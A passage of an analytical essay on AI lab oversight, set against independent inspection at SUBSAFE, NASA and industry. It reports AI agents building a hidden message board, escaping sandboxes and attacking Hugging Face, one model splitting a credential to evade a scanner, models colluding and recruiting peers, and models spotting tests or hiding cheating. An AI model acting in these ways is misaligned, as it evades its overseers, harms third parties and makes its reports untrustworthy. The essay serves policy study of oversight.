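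The programme divides authority among three groups. A programme manager is responsible for building or repairing the submarine on time and within budget. A separate technical authority sets the engineering requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. A third group, safety and quality assurance, checks whether the work meets those requirements. The programme manager can choose among options the technical authority finds acceptable, but cannot waive a requirement in order to meet a deadline.

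Before the Navy certifies a submarine, workers must produce "objective quality evidence", a record of a measurement, test or observation that somebody else can verify. Signing off a weld would not be enough without the test result. Auditors examine each submarine and visit the shipyards and offices that do the work. The Navy uses the story of the *Thresher* in annual staff training, which gives people who never saw the bad years a reason to keep doing the paperwork. After a series of lapses, the Navy reviewed the whole programme in the mid-1980s and strengthened the audits.

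In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It had lost only one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. This record is impressive but less conclusive than it looks, because most of the 16 sank before the end of the Second World War, when submarines were much less reliable. Only three sank between then and the start of SUBSAFE. One had a battery explosion and another was in a collision, so only the *Thresher* was clearly the kind of loss SUBSAFE was designed to prevent.

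At a rate of one such loss in 18 years, we would expect about 2.2 in the next 40. Even if the programme had changed nothing, the chance of seeing none would have been 11% (e^−2.2). Better designs would raise that chance. SUBSAFE probably helped, but the absence of sinkings is not strong proof by itself. More direct evidence came in January 2005, when the *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the badly damaged submarine surfaced and returned to port.

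The programme did not stop every false record either. According to the US Justice Department, the head metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on about 240 batches of steel for Navy submarines from 1985 to 2017. A colleague who was preparing to take over the job noticed suspicious test records. Objective quality evidence depends on the person who takes the measurements, and for 32 years no auditor repeated enough of the tests to expose the fraud. The Gujarat engineers' repeat measurements were designed to catch this kind of falsification.

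### Why the Columbia board wanted something similar

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch and damaged its heat protection. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not get them.

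The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003) found that the shuttle programme was responsible for schedule, cost and safety all at once. It could waive its own technical requirements, and more than 3,000 of the roughly 4,200 most critical items were flying under waivers. NASA's safety staff depended on the programme for money and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, NASA created a safety office at headquarters, but that office did not control the safety staff who worked with the shuttle programme.

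The board compared NASA with SUBSAFE and the Navy's nuclear reactor programme, and recommended an independent authority to control technical requirements and all waivers to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A programme manager who wanted to fly despite a known fault would then have to persuade someone who gained nothing from an on-time launch.

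NASA created such an authority before flights resumed in 2005, and the shuttle flew 22 more missions without another loss. That is weak evidence that the reform worked, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was (111/113)²², or about 67%. NASA also reduced the foam and began to inspect the heat shield in orbit, which could also have prevented a loss. The board based its case mainly on how the old arrangement had failed and on the Navy's experience.

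### The cases compared

The table scores each case on the five parts of independence, and these scores are judgements. "Pay and career" includes control over staffing, since managers can weaken a check by leaving its posts empty. "On paper" means checkers had a power they seldom used.

| Checkers | Reporting line | Pay and career | Access to information | Stop authority | Freedom to report outside |
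|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan and Subaru inspectors | Weak | Weak | Strong | On paper | Unclear |
| Kobe Steel quality staff | Weak | Weak | Strong | On paper | Unclear |
| Daihatsu certification staff | Weak | Weak | Mixed | On paper | Used in 2023 |
| Gujarat auditors, usual system | Strong | Weak | Strong | None | Strong |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | Strong | Strong | Strong | None | Strong |
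| Drug quality units | Mixed | Weak | Strong | Strong | Mixed |
| NASA safety staff before 2003 | Weak | Weak | Mixed | Weak | Unclear |
| SUBSAFE checkers | Strong | Mixed | Strong | Strong | Unclear |

The two Gujarat rows differ only in the auditors' pay and career, and false reports fell by 80%. Auditors from another organisation, with full access and a duty to report to the regulator, were unreliable when the plant controlled their fee. Embedded assessors at AI labs could face a similar problem even if they take no money, because a lab that chooses its assessors can decline to invite a critical one back.

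The Gujarat auditors also improved without stop authority, because the regulator already had it. An assessor doesn't need to hold every power if an honest report reaches someone who can act on it. The table doesn't show whether anyone rechecks the checkers' work, and rechecking was the other large change in Gujarat. Kobe Steel's false data came to light within weeks once people compared the reports with the original measurements, which the company could have done at any time in the previous ten years.

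## Do AI labs meet the conditions for checking their own work?

Kobe Steel went years without looking for false data. OpenAI's staff did notice in May 2026 that the company's models were behaving oddly, but two months later those models broke into another company. How this happened bears on every condition that helped factories check their own work: visible defects, a stable process, real authority to stop work, the time and skill to fix causes, and someone outside production to count defects.

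### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI trains and tests unreleased models as agents, with each copy of a model using software tools to work through a long task by itself. Each agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. In 2026 some agents found that they could leave files for other agents to read on an internal service that supplied software packages. They used the service as a message board and later as a route to the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards.

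Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, put together a timeline, largely from the company's own disclosures.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents leave messages for each other. An OpenAI team notices that month but does not understand the significance. |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability, but advise that stopping the test "was not required". |
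| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes the internal service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to wipe the message board. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. Agents find another way to communicate and get back onto the internet. |
| Later in July | Over a weekend, agents attack the AI platform Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |

About 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to target the company. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories.

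OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it ran the models with reduced safeguards to test their full hacking ability. The monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on these tests either. Testers have a good reason to switch off a model's refusals when measuring how well it can hack, but that doesn't justify leaving it unmonitored.

OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had announced the attack publicly and reported it to the police. The company in Deming's example that dismissed eight out of ten inspectors also learned about its defects from the people who received them. But a car part stays in the factory until final inspection, whereas these models did their damage during testing, so even an excellent inspector at the point of release would have been too late.

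### Are defects visible when they are made?

A worker who forgets a spring can see it in the dish within minutes, but a model's bad behavior may show up only after hours of work on a task that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which the company published the day before it disclosed the attack, describes failures that the tests before deployment had missed. A few staff saw them while using a model that could work by itself for very long periods.

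In one experiment, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system. But the model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions said to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it followed the benchmark's instructions instead. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour looking for a hole in it, found one and posted the results.

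In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the whole credential never reached the scanner. A check that looks at one action at a time could easily approve each of these steps.

However, the model had written in its reasoning that it was trying to get round the scanner. Car parts don't produce a record like this, so some defects may be easier to see in an AI model than in a car, as long as the model keeps writing down its reasoning and the lab reads it.

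Models are becoming less dependent on writing out their reasoning. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release, measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing out any steps (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

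Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models do this without instructions. AISI had warned in May that oversight could deteriorate (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the December results, that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected.

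Misbehavior is harder to catch when a monitor sees only a model's actions and not its reasoning. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while such a monitor watched. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. The result still weakens the case for relying on monitoring actions alone.

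OpenAI has become much faster at detecting problems. In the spring, agents left each other messages on a board for more than seven weeks before OpenAI accidentally wiped it. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task found a gap in its sandbox and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

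### Models that suspect a test

An AI model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, whereas a steel bar's strength does not depend on whether it is being tested. This is probably the biggest difference between checking a model and checking a factory product.

In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI acknowledged in December that its newer models can also often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

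Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then

misbehaviour seen in tests = real misbehaviour × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.2% of them. If it recognises 96%, they will see misbehaviour in 0.04%. A lab that ran 1,000 tests would then have a 67% chance of finding no misbehaviour, although the model would misbehave about 10 times in 1,000 real tasks.

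A model that suspects it is being tested is close to the worst case for a lab checking its own work. The lab cannot tell from test results alone whether the model behaves as well in real use. It may, either because suspecting a test doesn't change its behavior or because it suspects tests everywhere. To find out, the lab has to compare the test results with what the model does in real use.

Reading a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion does not reliably show whether it has identified a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports AISI's results for Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and mentioned it in 11% of interactions. Judged only by what the models wrote, the newer one would have seemed less aware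 of tests.

The same difficulty applies to the reported decline in cheating. In July, AISI reported that all five frontier models it had tested cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). By December, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026).

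Such an improvement could well be real, since the labs had spent months trying to train cheating out of their models. But the figures include only the cheating that checkers can detect, and AISI had described its own July counts as lower bounds because its monitor might have missed some cases. Detected cheating would fall whether models cheated less or hid it better, so the figures are as ambiguous as Boeing's defect counts.

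### Is the process stable enough to sample?

Deming's twenty workers repeated the same operation all week, so a sample of their work fairly represented the rest. An AI lab's output is more stable than theirs in one way and much less stable in another.

Copies of a model are identical, unlike springs from the same machine, which differ slightly. A lab that samples enough of a model's work on one kind of task can therefore estimate how often it will go wrong on similar tasks. But every copy has the same faults, so a rare weakness that somebody learns to trigger is present in all of them.

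The estimate also stops being useful when the tasks change. Suppose a lab runs 3,000 one-hour tasks without a single attempt to leave the sandbox. With 95% confidence, the rate of attempts is then below about 0.1% per task. If the lab now lets the model work for a week without a break, and the risk stays at 0.1% for each of the 168 hours, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − 0.999¹⁶⁸ ≈ 15%

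Even this assumes that the hundredth hour is no riskier than the first. That seems wrong, because OpenAI's long-running model found the hole in its sandbox only after an hour of persistence. OpenAI likewise concluded that tests should match the kind and length of work the model will do in real use.

Testing agents one at a time can also miss what they do together. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the Hugging Face attack took part in it, as Mowshowitz recounts in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. Each set aside its own unrelated task, often to help the others, and some tried to recruit agents that hesitated. Defective parts in a factory do not influence other parts in this way. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, concluded that nobody has good methods for overseeing large groups of agents.

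A new model adds to the problem because its developers have changed the process itself. Tests that suited models that stopped at the edge of the sandbox were a poor guide to one that kept trying to get past it. Each major model is like the first week on a new production line, when a sensible manager would add inspectors. Some lessons carry over. OpenAI found that training a model against tests built from past incidents made it safer in real use, but those tests cover only failures that somebody has already seen.

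### Who can stop the work?

OpenAI stopped its own work several times in 2026. It withdrew staff access to the long-running model after the failures in its sandbox, and later restored limited access with new safeguards. In August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After the agent reached an outside chatbot in September, the company stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

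These pauses are good evidence that a company with safety inside its research organisation can stop itself. The September pause began on the day the monitors found the problem, and an outside inspector would probably have had trouble acting that quickly.

The August pause looks less impressive next to the events of June and July. Staff had advised against stopping the hacking tests on 27 June, and OpenAI restarted them three days after the crash. It stopped on a larger scale only after Hugging Face had suffered the damage. One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI had the power to stop throughout, but the people who saw the warning signs did not think them serious enough to use it.

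At Toyota, the line stops by default once a worker pulls the cord, and OpenAI introduced a similar rule in August. When its monitors raise a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

In September, stopping the agent's work took about two and a half hours. If the rule applied to that alert, the teams broke it. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This will help if the delay was technical, but the control still depends on somebody giving the order.

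Restarting also requires judgement, and OpenAI assessed its own work against criteria it had not published. Before it restored access to the long-running model, it replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It did not report the number of replays, the share of bad actions the safeguards caught or the share they would have needed to catch.

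OpenAI rated some cases as low severity that an outsider might have judged more harshly. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into colleagues' computing environments. In another, it ran a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. An outsider might also have agreed with OpenAI, but nobody outside the company could have checked its decision against a standard.

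Something similar happened with Astra. The Preparedness Framework left safeguards for the Critical level to be worked out later, before any model reached it. OpenAI rated Astra Critical while still rewriting the framework, and Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising safeguards "at the moment of need". Improvised safeguards can be good, but a company that writes a standard when it already has a model to approve has an obvious temptation to choose one the model can meet.

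OpenAI's board committee provides a check from outside management. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked to delay model releases, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said there had been no pushback. However, the members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures before the Hugging Face attack.

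Competition limits what any one lab's stop authority can achieve. OpenAI has argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, and in December it proposed shared rules requiring labs to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal did not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check. Settling those details before the next model is ready would answer part of the objection about unpublished criteria.

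### Do they fix the causes?

OpenAI's research staff are highly skilled, and they sometimes fix the root of a problem, which outside inspectors probably could not do. When the long-running model went wrong, they found that their models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. After they trained the model to remember better, it followed its instructions for longer. An inspector could have reported the escape from the sandbox without being able to retrain the model. Taiichi Ohno advocated this kind of root-cause fix at Toyota.

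The company has also put resources into monitoring. In August it estimated that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. Using that much extra computing power shows more commitment than a new policy document would, but it also makes monitoring tempting to cut. A lab that falls behind schedule could switch off some monitoring and immediately get more research done, much like the team in the capability trap that skips its improvement hours.

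The response to the crash on 4 July was closer to replacing the fuse in Ohno's example than to finding out why it blew. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests, and the agents soon found another way out. To find the cause, OpenAI would have had to ask why agents were writing files to a package service, why nobody had understood the messages in May, and why the staff who responded in June thought the tests could continue.

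OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. Mowshowitz thought its engineering remedies were good but found little reflection in it on the company's decisions or its safety culture. Decisions and culture are harder for a company to investigate by itself, because the people who made the decisions may also oversee the report.

### Who keeps the count?

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outsiders to investigate the attack. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the source of much of what the public knows about how the agents worked together. But the investigation began after the harm and covered one incident. In October METR also reported that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents had gaps in its coverage.

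OpenAI's own monitors supply the count of routine misbehaviour. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This is better than leaving the decision to the team whose model misbehaved. But the group's members are OpenAI leaders, so the company still controls which incidents the public learns about.

Outsiders cannot calculate a defect rate from published incidents because they do not know the total amount of work, a figure also missing from the records at Deming's plant. Ten incidents in a month could be alarming or reassuring, depending on whether the lab ran a thousand agents or a hundred million, and on how many of them it monitored. More incidents in the next report could mean that the models got worse or that the monitoring improved.

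AISI comes closest to counting faults from outside the labs, because it runs the same tests on different companies' models before release and publishes some of the results. It can therefore show trends that a lab might not want to publicize, such as the rise in silent reasoning. But it cannot easily match Toyota's audit of finished cars or the J. D. Power survey, which counted faults in the real product. AISI mostly observes models in tests, and many models now identify these as likely tests.

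In a 20 July statement about the long-running model, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. That may well have been true of the work it was monitoring, but agents in tests without those monitors had already broken into Hugging Face.

### What a lab can take back

AI labs, like software companies, can fix many faults by rolling back an update. A lab can try an update on a few users, read their complaints, and restore the old version if the chatbot has become rude or worse at arithmetic. Self-inspection with good monitoring may be enough for faults like these.

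Other faults are harder to undo, or impossible:

| Fault | What the lab can undo |
|---|---|
| A new version gives worse answers | Nearly everything, by restoring the old version |
| A model publishes something private | It can delete the original, but not other people's copies |
| A model attacks another company | It can stop its own agents, but not recover the copied data |
| Somebody steals a model's weights | Almost nothing |

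A model's weights are the numbers that make it up after training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. OpenAI thinks Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anyone who stole its weights could remove the safeguards and use that ability indefinitely.

Copies spread fast, as a harmless example shows. When the long-running model posted its results on GitHub against instructions, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the model's idea, including one by an Anthropic model. If the post had contained a method for attacking banks, closing it would not have helped much.

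OpenAI argues that gradual deployment is the best way to find what tests miss, and its experience with the long-running model supports this. Limiting a model to a few staff works like a software company's trial group. But people in a trial group usually bear most of the risk themselves, while an AI agent that escapes its limits can harm people who never agreed to take part, as happened to Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in 2026 that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

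Deming's cost rule supports the same conclusion. Extra checks soon cost more than they save when a lab can undo a fault, but a second check is worth paying for when it can't, even if the check rarely finds anything. The factories that gave up separate inspectors offer little guidance on faults that can't be undone, because few of their defects could do as much harm.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

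In autumn 2026 OpenAI began to build a more formal check into its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves from one to the next:

1. Research. The model trains and works in sandboxes without internet access, and OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring.
2. Staff use. The model leaves the sandbox and can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. OpenAI now depends more on the model's own good behaviour, which it tests beforehand, and continues to monitor everything the model does.
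3. Public release. OpenAI adds further tests, including outside testing of its most capable models, and investigates suspicious use afterwards.

This fits the Hugging Face experience better than a single decision at launch, because it treats staff use as a separate risk. It is also closer to what Deming wanted, with checks between operations as well as at the end.

OpenAI also wants developers to write structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case covers a system's use in one particular setting. A good argument that a model is safe in a sandbox does not show that it is safe with access to the company's source code.

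A safety case for a training run might start with the claim that the model cannot reach the internet. The developers would break this into smaller claims, such as that two separate barriers block every connection and that an alarm sounds if one fails. They would then attach evidence to each, such as the results of attempts to break through. A sceptical reader can challenge any of the claims or the evidence for it. After September, that reader could ask whether anyone had tested the system that turns internet names into addresses, which the agent used to get out.

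OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complications. A reviewer will therefore have to accept some weak steps in the argument and judge how many are too many, which again raises the problem of who should judge.

The same documents could support a working check or a formality, depending largely on when OpenAI sets the criteria for passing. A model can fail if the criteria are written before the test results come in, but reviewers who settle them afterwards, with a launch date approaching, will find it much easier to describe whatever safeguards the model has as sufficient.

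Reviewers also have to see the weakest cases in order to reject them. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, which suggests that it does not have to. Over time, a record of the reviews would show whether they had ever held a model back, changed its safeguards or required the developers to provide better evidence.

OpenAI could also test the reviewers by giving them a safety case with a deliberate flaw, much as planted faults test an inspector. It already tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes. It would also need to reopen old cases when events prove an assumption wrong. A leak that disproves one claim may undermine every other case that relies on the same barrier, but a company that treats safety cases as paperwork will fix the leak without revisiting those cases.

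### The inspector's jobs that remain

The best argument for embedding safety staff is that they can do things no visiting inspector can. They know how a model was trained and where it went wrong last time. They can change its training months before anyone plans a launch. OpenAI says it now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. Their monitors can examine a model's internal activity as it produces each word, which takes access and computing power that outsiders seldom get. They can also respond to problems within minutes.

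This makes embedded staff good at finding defects, the first of an inspector's four jobs. They may also be good at deterrence, because researchers could take more care when the colleague at the next desk is responsible for safety, but nobody has measured whether they do.

It is more doubtful that safety staff at AI labs can stop the release of a defective model. OpenAI's embedded teams can raise an alarm and pause a training run, but executives can still release a model against the safety group's advice unless the board committee stops them.

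Of the inspector's jobs, embedding safety staff helps least with keeping the record. The staff who know how often OpenAI's models misbehave report to a vice president responsible for both research and safety. They may count carefully, but if the rate rises just before a launch, the first people to see it will be those with the most to lose from publishing it.
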